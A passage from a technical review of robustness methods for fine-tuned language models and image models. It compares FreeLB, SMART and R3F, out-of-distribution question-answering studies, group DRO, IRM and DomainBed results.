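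Ordinary projected gradient training updates the weights using only the final altered example and discards the gradients from earlier steps. FreeLB uses the weight gradients from all K steps, as if the batch contained K altered copies of each text. The "free" in its name refers to these gradients, which the backward pass yields with almost no extra computation.

FreeLB is less adversarial than its description suggests when K, the number of ascent steps, is small. On MNLI, K was 2, so half of the training signal came from inputs with only random noise added, and the other half came from inputs one ascent step later. FreeLB computed a second ascent step but never trained on the result.

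Zhu and colleagues also had to adapt the method to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If different parts are off at each step, each step attacks a slightly different network. Keeping the same parts off for all K steps raised the median score on RTE, a small inference task, from 87.1 to 88.1.

### SMART and R3F

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keep the search but change its target. FreeLB looks for embeddings that raise the loss on the correct label, whereas SMART looks for embeddings that change the model's output, whether or not the output was right. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

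λ · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KLₛ(f(x), f(x′))

Here x stands for the original embeddings, x′ for the altered ones, f for the model's output probabilities, and λ for the weight of the penalty. KLₛ is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the original embeddings, and 0.7 and 0.3 with the altered ones, KLₛ is 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.054. For comparison, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if the first class is correct.

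SMART also penalises updates that move the model's outputs far from those of a running average of its recent versions. This keeps fine-tuning from moving the model quickly away from its pretrained state.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the search altogether. R3F minimises

L(θ) + λ · KLₛ(f(x), f(x + z))

where z is random noise from a normal or uniform distribution. The noise is tiny, with a scale of 0.00001. R3F runs the model once on the original embeddings and once on the noisy ones, then penalises any difference between the outputs. A variant called R4F also limits how strongly the final classification layer can amplify a change in its input. The literature sometimes refers to the two together as RXF.

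| | FreeLB | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the embeddings | ascent on the loss | ascent on the change in output | random noise |
| What training lowers | loss on altered embeddings | ordinary loss plus change in output | ordinary loss plus change in output |
| Cost per update, in forward passes (standard training: 3) | at least 6 | at least 6 | 4 |

The costs are Aghajanyan and colleagues' own count, which treats a backward pass as equal to two forward passes.

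Aghajanyan and colleagues designed R3F to prevent what they call representational collapse, in which fine-tuning on one task destroys information useful for others. To test for it, they fine-tuned a model on the sentiment of film reviews, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. R3F or R4F did best on every task, and both consistently beat SMART. The experiment measures how well a model's features serve new tasks, not how well the model does the same task on new data.

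Sources disagree about how to classify these methods. Awadalla and colleagues describe FreeLB and RXF as adversarial training. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) groups R3F, FreeLB and SMART as methods that reduce collapse, though FreeLB and SMART do so only implicitly. The second description is more accurate for R3F, since it does not search for a worst-case perturbation.

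### Can noise replace the search?

Random noise is likely to be weaker because, in a space with many thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A step perpendicular to the gradient leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation. In the example with gradient (3, 4), the step (0.08, −0.06) is perpendicular to the gradient and as long as the adversarial step.

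Miyato and colleagues tested this by replacing the adversarial change with noise of a fixed size. The error rate on IMDB was 7.20 percent, only slightly better than the 7.39 percent from ordinary training and well above the 6.21 percent from adversarial training. They also tested a version that, like SMART, penalised changes in the output and could therefore learn from unlabelled reviews too. Its error rate was 5.91 percent with the adversarial search and 6.78 percent with noise.

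The noise condition in that last comparison closely resembles R3F, yet Aghajanyan and colleagues report that R3F matches or beats the adversarial methods. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Miyato and colleagues used recurrent networks with much less pretraining, while R3F's results come from large pretrained transformers. With such models, much of the benefit may come from keeping fine-tuning gentle, and it may matter little which small change to the embeddings does this.

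SMART's experiments give this explanation some support. On RTE, ordinary BERT scored 63.5 percent and SMART scored 71.2. With the restriction on updates but no adversarial penalty, SMART still scored 70.8. On the much larger MNLI dataset, however, removing the penalty eliminated most of the gain, lowering accuracy from 85.6 to 84.8 percent, compared with 84.5 for ordinary BERT.

### What the original papers measured

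The main test for all three methods was GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. It also raised the score of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8, with an ensemble of seven models for each task. SMART improved on BERT-base in all eight tasks that Jiang and colleagues compared, with the largest gains on small datasets.

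Some of these gains depend on a weak baseline. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large scored 90.2 with standard fine-tuning and 90.6 with FreeLB. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained the standard version for longer and corrected a known flaw in its optimiser. These changes alone raised the median to 90.8, above FreeLB. Their own method R3F reached 91.1, but their other method, R4F, had a median of only 90.0, although they claim that both improve on standard fine-tuning throughout.

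Zhu and colleagues also tested FreeLB on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 64.4 to 65.4 percent on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, FreeLB beat their own baseline by 1.25 points on the development set. On the test set it scored 72.2 percent, compared with a published result of 72.1 for ordinary RoBERTa. R3F also improved summarisation, with gains ranging from 0.2 points on news articles to about 6 on Reddit posts, measured by overlap with reference summaries.

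Nearly all these tests were in-distribution. SMART's paper has a section on "domain adaptation", but its models trained on labelled examples from the target dataset. Its robustness test used ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult inference problems, but the training data also included ANLI.

The few out-of-distribution tests involve natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI has a "matched" test set from the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" one from other genres. GLUE adds a hand-written diagnostic set for models trained on MNLI. XNLI translates the task into other languages. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on English alone, then tested it on all of them.

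None of the papers tests whether the OOD gains exceed what the ID gains would predict. A line between the scores of a smaller and a larger version of the same ordinary model gives a rough prediction. BERT-base scored 84.6 on matched (ID) and 83.4 on mismatched (OOD) MNLI, and BERT-Large scored 86.7 and 85.9, so each additional point of ID accuracy goes with about 1.2 points of OOD accuracy. The last column of the table applies such a line to each result, using XLM-R Base and Large for the other languages.

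| Method and model | OOD test | ID gain | OOD gain | OOD gain predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB, BERT-base | other genres | +1.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| FreeLB, BERT-base | diagnostic set | +1.1 | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| SMART, BERT-base | other genres | +1.1 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| R3F, XLM-R Large | 14 other languages | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| R4F, XLM-R Large | 14 other languages | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

Every method raised OOD scores, so each has positive relative robustness. But the gains are close to the predictions, so there is little sign of effective robustness. The predictions come from a line through only two models, which is too crude to make differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points meaningful.

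SMART is the only method above its line, by about 0.3 points, which is roughly one standard error for an accuracy of 85 percent on 10,000 examples. Its figures also come from development sets, while the line comes from test sets. Jiang and colleagues argue that SMART reduces the effect of the shift, citing its higher score on the mismatched set (86.0) than on the matched one (85.6). But ordinary BERT had nearly equal scores on the two sets, so there was little loss to reduce. On the official test sets, SMART with RoBERTa scored slightly higher on matched (91.0) than on mismatched (90.8), as is usual.

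More recent work on large language models tends to separate adversarial robustness from out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general objective that adds together the loss on original inputs, the loss on the worst altered inputs, and the distance between the two. FreeLB corresponds roughly to the second term and SMART to the third. But the survey covers adversarial robustness, which mostly concerns noisy or manipulated prompts, separately from OOD robustness, where it discusses topics such as recognising unfamiliar inputs and fine-tuning only a few parameters.

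The original papers on FreeLB, SMART and R3F did not test extractive question answering on passages from a new source. Awadalla and colleagues later ran this test on FreeLB and RXF, and neither method noticeably improved robustness.

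## What happened when the methods were tested on question answering?

Awadalla and colleagues' null result for FreeLB and R3F matters only if ordinary models do worse on text from a new source and could in principle avoid the drop. Two years earlier, Miller and colleagues had used four new test sets to show that both conditions hold.

### Four test sets from one procedure

Question-answering datasets usually differ in more than their texts. Their makers also use different instructions, workers and kinds of question, and people find some datasets much harder than others. Human F1, for example, differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN articles. If a model does worse on NewsQA, the change of text may be only part of the reason.

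Miller and colleagues removed most of these differences by repeating the procedure that produced SQuAD and changing only the source of the passages. They used the original code where they could, gave crowdworkers the same instructions and interface, and matched passage lengths. The new passages came from Wikipedia, New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then tested over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new test sets, without retraining or adjusting them.

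The table shows how many points the models and a human baseline lost relative to SQuAD. The slope is the number of F1 points that models gain on the new set for each additional point on SQuAD.

| New test set | Questions | Average model loss, F1 | Average model loss, exact match | Human loss, F1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
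| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Models lost only 1.5 points on the new Wikipedia set, so repeating SQuAD's collection procedure produced a set close to the original. Years of competition also don't appear to have tuned models to the old SQuAD test set. If they had, gains on it would at some point have stopped producing gains on the new Wikipedia questions, but the relationship between the two scores stayed almost perfectly linear.

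Models did fairly well on newspaper articles but badly on Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Exact match fell more than F1, which suggests that models often still found part of the answer but got its boundaries wrong. Stronger models lost less on Reddit and Amazon, as the slopes greater than 1 indicate, but even BERT-Large lost 11.5 points on Reddit.

For the human baseline, graduate students and postdocs from the research team answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 training questions and comparing their answers with the official ones. Their scores fell nearly as much on new Wikipedia passages as on Reddit posts or Amazon product reviews, so the change of source seems to have had almost no effect on them. Models' scores fell 1.5 points on new Wikipedia passages, then about another 12.5 points on Reddit and 16 on Amazon.

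### Difficulty explains little of the loss

Reddit posts and product reviews might still contain more questions of the kinds that models already found hard in SQuAD. To test this, Miller and colleagues sorted the SQuAD questions by type of answer, measured each model's F1 on each type, and reweighted these scores by how common each type is in the new set. For example, a model that scores 100 when the answer is a noun phrase and 75 when it is a place averages 87.5 if the two types are equally common. In a new set with 30 percent noun phrases and 70 percent places, its predicted average is 82.5, a loss of 5 points from the change of mix alone.

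On Reddit, the change in answer types predicted an average loss of only 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14.0. Miller and colleagues repeated the calculation with syntactic divergence, a measure of how much a question's grammar differs from that of the sentence containing the answer. This predicted a loss of 1.9 points.

They also labelled 192 questions from each set by hand for the kind of reasoning required, and here the sets did differ. Connecting a question's wording with the passage required world knowledge for 8.3 percent of the questions in SQuAD, compared with 20.3 percent on Reddit and 18.8 percent on Amazon. But reweighting by type of reasoning predicted almost no loss, and passage length did not explain the losses either.

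Bad questions did not cause the models' low scores on the Amazon set. Miller and colleagues inspected 1,839 questions on which the crowdworkers' answers differed, removed 46 of them, and discarded some of the answers to 282. These changes lowered the models' average F1 by only 0.09 points.

These calculations detect only difficulty that varies between the chosen categories. A question about a place may be harder on Reddit than in Wikipedia for reasons that no category captures. The results show some sign of this, since models lost less on questions that all the crowdworkers answered the same way, and such questions tend to be clearer. The human scores are therefore better evidence that models could avoid most of the loss.

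### Over 350 models on 15 datasets

Awadalla and colleagues combined the four test sets with 11 others from MRQA, a 2019 competition on generalisation in question answering. The additional passages include news reports, medical articles, school textbooks, English exams, film plots and web search results. The test is broader than Miller and colleagues' study but less controlled, because the 11 datasets also differ from SQuAD in how their makers wrote the questions. Awadalla and colleagues trained models only on SQuAD and also used it as the ID test. Their main OOD score was the average F1 over the 15 other datasets.

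The models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters and covered the three main language model designs. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole text at once, decoder-only models such as GPT-2 generate text one token at a time, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two. Awadalla and colleagues adapted the models to question answering in several ways.

| Way of adapting the model | What it involves | Effective robustness |
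|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | updating all parameters and adding a layer that selects the answer span | about zero (the baseline) |
| FreeLB and R3F | full fine-tuning with altered embeddings | no noticeable gain |
| Adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA | training a small set of parameters and freezing the rest | no noticeable gain |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | training a span-selecting model on 16 to 1,024 examples | about the same as the baseline |
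| Few-shot prompt fine-tuning | training on 16 to 1,024 examples to generate the answer as text | above the baseline |
| In-context learning | one or four examples in the prompt, no training | well above the baseline |
| Zero-shot inference | no examples and no training | well above the baseline |

In this test, adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA were not noticeably more or less robust than fine-tuning all the parameters. This is a little surprising, because these methods leave most of the pretrained model unchanged, and earlier work had suggested that this might make a model more robust.

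Design and size made no clear difference either. Encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models were equally robust when they had the same kind of span-selecting layer, although the comparison could not control for differences in their pretraining texts. Among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, effective robustness did not correlate strongly with the number of parameters. Larger models may still give better answers on new data, but only by about as much as their SQuAD scores predict.

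Awadalla and colleagues are not entirely consistent about models trained on all of SQuAD to generate the answer as text. They list only few-shot prompt fine-tuning, in-context learning and zero-shot inference as exceptions to the common trend, but elsewhere they describe prompt fine-tuning in general as more robust than training with a span-selecting layer.

The best in-context model had higher effective robustness than the best fine-tuned model on SQuAD, but it did only about as well on the other datasets and was more than 10 points worse on SQuAD itself. Its higher effective robustness was therefore no reason to choose it for unfamiliar text.

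### How strong is the result for FreeLB and R3F?

Awadalla and colleagues used the official code for FreeLB, which searches for harmful changes to the embeddings, and R3F, which adds random noise. They applied the two methods only to encoder-only models and reported one setting for each method.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
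| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.000005 | 0.00003 |
| Learning-rate decay | linear | linear | polynomial |
| Settings specific to the method | – | m = 2, α = 0.1, ε = 0.6 | λ = 1.0, normal noise of scale 0.00001 |

R3F also used a weight decay of 0.01 and a warm-up ratio of 0.06. For FreeLB, α is the step size and ε is the limit, as before, and m is presumably the number of ascent steps.

If so, this is a mild form of adversarial training, since half of FreeLB's training signal comes from embeddings with only random noise added. A longer search or a larger change to the embeddings might have had more effect, good or bad. Awadalla and colleagues tried several learning rates for some of the prompt-based models, but they don't mention doing this for FreeLB or R3F.

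FreeLB also used a sixth of the ordinary learning rate, so a FreeLB model and its ordinary counterpart differ in more than the adversarial step. Effective robustness partly accounts for this, but Awadalla and colleagues do not report relative robustness, which would require pairs of models that differ only in the method.

Each fine-tuned model in the study comes from a single training run, and runs with a different data order or different starting weights sometimes give quite different results. To check for this, Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large six times, and its average effective robustness barely changed. The average over 15 datasets is also probably steadier than the score on any one of them, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large gain because of one bad run.

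The result rules out an improvement large enough to close much of the gap between models and people, but not a slight one. "No noticeable improvement" describes where the points lie on a plot that covers models from very weak to very strong, and an improvement of half a point would be hard to see there.

The test also didn't cover most other robustness interventions. It left out WiSE-FT, SMART and group DRO, which trains a model to do well on the worst-performing group in its training data. It also had no counterpart of the image augmentations that helped with renditions. Awadalla and colleagues note two more limits. They trained only on SQuAD, whose Wikipedia passages may be a poor basis for generalising to other domains, and they left out models with components built for particular tasks, such as a calculator for arithmetic questions.

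R3F did not come from vision, so the largest test on question answering covers only one method adapted from vision, in one setting and on one type of model.

### What the "discrepancy" refers to

Awadalla and colleagues note a discrepancy between their result for FreeLB and R3F and those of earlier language papers, which had reported that the methods improve generalisation. This is a disagreement among language studies, not a difference between vision and language. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that it may arise from their focus on question answering, on which they say the earlier papers did not evaluate the methods. That claim is slightly too strong, since FreeLB's developers did test it on multiple-choice questions, though not with passages from a new source.

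Awadalla and colleagues call their trends "qualitatively similar" to those in image classification. They note that in both fields, zero-shot models are more robust than fine-tuned ones and robustness interventions failed to help across several natural shifts. They also say that the choice of pretraining data made no difference in vision. That is a little too negative, because Taori and colleagues found small gains on some natural shifts from much larger training sets. But Awadalla and colleagues are right about the interventions, since adversarial training gave no consistent gain on ImageNetV2 either.

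### Three datasets that differ from the average

An average over 15 datasets can hide large differences, but Awadalla and colleagues found similar trends on most of the datasets. They discuss three exceptions, none of which involves an unusual gain from FreeLB or R3F.

Nearly all models scored almost as well on the new Wikipedia set as on SQuAD, as one would expect, since both sets come from Wikipedia. A robustness intervention therefore has almost no drop in score to prevent on the new set, yet the set counts as one of the 15 shifts in the average.

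SearchQA pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with passages assembled from Google search results. For fine-tuned models, each additional point on SQuAD brought a smaller gain on SearchQA than on other datasets. Zero-shot and in-context models also lost their usual advantage, except for the large models GPT-J and OPT 175B. Part of this loss may come from the set-up, because Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens for in-context learning, which would remove any answer that appears later. They don't mention doing this for zero-shot inference, so the cut can't explain the whole loss.

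SearchQA may also be a poor test of robustness. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked SQuAD-trained models by their scores on each of several OOD datasets. They compared these rankings with a ranking of the same models by how little they relied on known shortcuts, such as picking an answer because it is close to words from the question. The rank correlation was 0.75 for NewsQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, a dataset of Google search queries. Scores on SQuAD itself had a correlation of 0.70, so they indicated shortcut reliance much better than scores on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions.

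Štefánik and colleagues suspect that formatting is the cause. SearchQA passages contain special markers between search results, and a model's score may depend largely on how it handles them. They tested only five shortcuts, so a dataset with a low correlation may still reveal other weaknesses. But the 350-model test gives SearchQA and NaturalQuestions the same weight as each of the other 13 datasets.

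The third exception is DROP, whose questions require reasoning steps such as arithmetic over a Wikipedia passage. Models below about 70 F1 on SQuAD improved slowly on DROP as their SQuAD scores rose, while those above 70 improved quickly, so a single straight line does not fit both groups. A line fitted to strong fine-tuned models and extended below 70 predicts too low a score for weak models, which then look more robust than they are. This makes few-shot models harder to judge on DROP, but it is much less of a problem for fully fine-tuned models like those with FreeLB and R3F.

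### Smaller tests of other methods

In a smaller study, *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD with several kinds of altered training data. One kind, adversarial augmentation, is close to FreeLB. It follows an earlier method for images and changes the word embeddings to raise the loss. The team tested the models on Miller and colleagues' four sets and on BioASQ, a set of questions about medical articles. The table gives F1 for standard training and the change in F1 for four of the alternatives.

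| Training method | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| Adversarial changes to embeddings | +0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Random Gaussian noise on embeddings | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| Dropping random words | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
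| Replacing words with BERT's suggestions | −2.1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | −3.5 | −3.6 | −5.3 |

Adversarial augmentation raised the SQuAD score by only 0.1. Based on the slopes in Miller and colleagues' study, an increase of that size should raise the score on each of their four test sets by about 0.1, but the actual gains averaged about 0.6. The method may therefore have added about half a point of effective robustness.

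These gains are weak evidence of robustness. The largest came on new Wikipedia passages, which differ little from the training data. On Reddit and Amazon, where models' scores drop the most, random noise did slightly better than the adversarial search. Miller and colleagues report an F1 score of about 76 on Amazon with an uncertainty of 0.7 points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between methods still mean very little.

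A gain of half a point would also be almost invisible in Awadalla and colleagues' plots, so the two studies are compatible. At best, training with mild adversarial changes to embeddings recovers a small part of a drop of more than 10 points on Reddit and Amazon.

Changing whole words did much more harm. Scores fell on every dataset when BERT replaced some of the words. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in meaning, which may also explain why the BERT variant did poorly in Yoo and Qi's study.

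Lee and colleagues' method, SWEP, works in almost the opposite way to an adversarial attack. A small network reads the question and passage and chooses how much noise to apply to each word. It learns to keep the correct answer likely, while a penalty stops the noise from shrinking to nothing by keeping it close to a fixed random distribution. They report that SWEP outperformed the other augmentation methods and even a model trained with about 240,000 extra synthetic question-answer pairs. But SWEP also raised exact match on SQuAD from 81.3 to 82.2 percent, so some of its OOD gain is what any model with better ordinary accuracy would show.

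In *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) also tried to change what a model relies on. Their starting point was that models often answer correctly when the input barely makes sense. With the words in each sentence shuffled, BERT-base still reached an F1 of 26.5, compared with 10.8 for people. With the sentences of the passage shuffled, BERT-base scored 83.9 and people scored 53.2. Such a model probably uses spurious correlations, like matching words, where people use grammar and context.

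Shinoda and colleagues therefore trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base to be unsure about damaged inputs. They minimised

L − Σ λₛ · H(output on input with damage s)

where L is the ordinary loss, s runs over four kinds of damage, and λₛ sets the weight of each. H is the entropy of the model's output. It is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible answers, so subtracting it rewards uncertainty. The four kinds of damage were shuffling words, shuffling sentences, deleting the question, and deleting function words such as "the" and "of".

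As intended, the training lowered RoBERTa-base's F1 on shuffled sentences from 87.3 to 34.8 and on shuffled words from 29.3 to 9.7. Its score on intact SQuAD questions stayed at about 91. But performance on five other datasets and on decoy-sentence attacks like AddSent did not improve and sometimes got worse. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that shuffled text is so unlike real text that learning to reject it may not help with real text from a new source.

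Training on one kind of damaged input often failed to carry over to another, much as with image corruptions. After BERT-base was trained to give low-confidence answers when the question was missing, it was still nearly as confident as before when function words were missing.

*Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) reports more positive results, with significant improvements on out-of-domain datasets and under two types of attack. Most datasets assume that each question has a single answer span, and models may learn this as a shortcut, so the method changes the loss function and adds synthetic answers to the training data. Because the method is specific to question answering, its success would not show that a general robustness intervention carries over from vision.

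### Newer models

The newest models in the 350-model test date from 2022, and a search found no rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), examines whether newer models share the weaknesses of older ones. It tests encoder-only models on realistic changes to SQuAD passages, then tests large language models and the encoder-decoder model FLAN-T5 on the examples that caused errors. Many of the errors carried over. However, testing on altered passages is different from testing on text from a new source, and the effect of FreeLB or R3F on newer models under dataset shift remains unknown.

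## Do methods that use several domains or labelled groups do better?

FreeLB, R3F and most image augmentations can work with training data from a single source, which contain little information about how text or photographs vary between sources. Other methods need either data from several sources, or domains, such as hospitals or question-answering datasets, or a label that assigns each example to a group. For both images and text, these methods have helped with groups that are rare in the training data, but they have seldom beaten standard training on domains absent from it.

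### Three training objectives

Domain-adversarial training tries to remove from a model's features anything that reveals an example's domain. Despite its name, it doesn't alter the inputs as adversarial training does. The adversary is a second classifier that guesses the domain from the features. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a feature extractor feeds both a label predictor and this domain classifier, and training looks for a balance point of

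L − λ · D

where L is the loss on the task, D is the domain classifier's loss, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The feature extractor and label predictor change to lower this quantity, while the domain classifier changes to raise it, which means guessing domains better.

A gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier makes this possible with ordinary training software. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes how the layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. Suppose the gradient of D with respect to some feature is −2, so raising the feature would make the domains easier to tell apart. Ordinary gradient descent would raise it. With λ = 1, the layer turns −2 into +2, and the feature extractor lowers the feature instead.

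The method comes from domain adaptation, where unlabelled examples from the test domain are available during training. Without them, it can only make the training domains look alike, which doesn't guarantee that a new domain will resemble them. It can also remove useful information. If 80 percent of kitchen reviews are positive but only 40 percent of electronics reviews are, any feature that predicts sentiment also helps predict the domain, so the method may remove it.

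Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows features to differ between domains but requires their relation to the label to stay the same. It looks for features φ and a linear classifier w that minimise

Σ R_d(w ∘ φ), subject to w being the best linear classifier on φ in every training domain d

where R_d is the average loss in domain d. In practice, a penalty replaces the strict condition.

Suppose 90 percent of kitchen reviews containing the word "cheap" are positive, compared with 60 percent of electronics reviews containing it. No single classifier based on this word is best in both domains, so IRM should discard it as spurious. IRM should keep "excellent" if 95 percent of the reviews containing it are positive in both domains. But if "cheap" were equally favourable in both training domains and unfavourable in a third, IRM could not detect the problem.

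Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss of model θ on group g ]

A group can be a domain, or a combination of a label and some other attribute, such as contradictory sentence pairs without a negation word. Minimizing the largest group loss also limits the loss on every mixture of the training groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest. It gives no guarantee for a group outside the training data.

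### Average loss and worst-group loss can prefer different models

Suppose 90 percent of the training examples belong to a common group and 10 percent to a rare one, and training could produce either of two models.

| | Loss on common group | Loss on rare group | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.4 |

Standard training selects A because its average loss is lower, while group DRO selects B. Which model is better in use depends on how much of the test data comes from the rare group. If the rare group makes up half the test data, A's average loss rises to 0.80 and B's only to 0.35. The two models have the same average loss when the rare group makes up about 15 percent of the data, and A is better below that share.

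Finding a model like B requires a training algorithm that gives more weight to the group on which the model does worse. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group a weight. After each example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then scales the model's update by that group's weight. If both groups start at 0.5, η is 1, and the losses are those of model A, one example from each group moves the weights to about 0.2 for the common group and 0.8 for the rare one, so each rare example then has four times as much influence as a common one. Training takes less than 5 percent longer than standard training.

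### Group DRO on known groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on two image tasks and one language task, each with a known spurious correlation. One image task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images the team made by pasting birds onto water or land backgrounds, usually matching the type of bird. The other is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. The language task uses the inference dataset MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nobody" often signal a contradiction because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. Dividing the examples by label and by whether they contain negation gives six groups. The smallest, in which the sentence contains negation but does follow from the other, has only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

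The table gives test accuracy in percent. Upweighting is a simpler alternative that samples every group equally often.

| Task | Average, standard training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

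Group DRO therefore carried over from images to text, though its gain on MNLI (11.3 points) was smaller than its gains on the two image tasks (27.7 and 41.1 points). Average accuracy fell on all three tasks, so better overall accuracy cannot explain these gains.

Group DRO did not carry over unchanged to large neural networks. These networks can fit every training example, which brings the loss near zero in every group and so satisfies both the average objective of standard training and the worst-group objective of group DRO. With ordinary settings and long training, group DRO reached 66.4 percent accuracy on the worst MNLI group, hardly better than the 65.7 percent from standard training, and it brought no gain on the hair-colour task. It worked well only when the team kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly.

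With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO raised the image models' worst-group accuracy on hair colour from 37.8 to 86.7 percent. The same kind of penalty did not help BERT on MNLI, but stopping training early did. Upweighting also helped on both image tasks but not on MNLI, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. A team that copied the image settings could easily have concluded that group DRO does not work for text.

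Rare groups may need even more emphasis than they would get based on their training loss alone. In one group DRO model for the bird task, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to testing on the smallest group, which had 56 training images, but only 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on the bird task from 84.6 to 90.5 percent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

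All these results required someone to identify the spurious correlation beforehand and label the training examples accordingly. Sagawa and colleagues report that imperfect groups can still work, but the test groups were always present in the training data. That is much easier than applying a model trained only on Wikipedia to Amazon reviews.

### Unseen domains in vision

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the main test on unseen image domains. DomainBed contains seven collections of images, each divided into domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train a model on all but one domain in a collection, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every domain.

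Earlier papers had often tuned their methods in different ways or not explained how they chose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave standard training and eight specialised methods the same network, the same augmentations and 20 random settings for each held-out domain. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three ways of choosing among the settings: by accuracy on spare examples from the training domains, on a training domain left out for this purpose, or on the test domain. The last shows how much better tuning might help, but it is not a fair benchmark because a developer would not have labelled test data.

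The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the seven collections. CORAL, like domain-adversarial training, makes features similar across domains, but by matching their means and covariances.

| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a left-out training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
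| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

No method beat standard training by more than a point on average, however the settings were chosen. Standard training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, for example by 85.7 to 84.5 percent on PACS, the collection with cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They say this doesn't refute the earlier papers, because some of the competing methods might also improve with the same changes.

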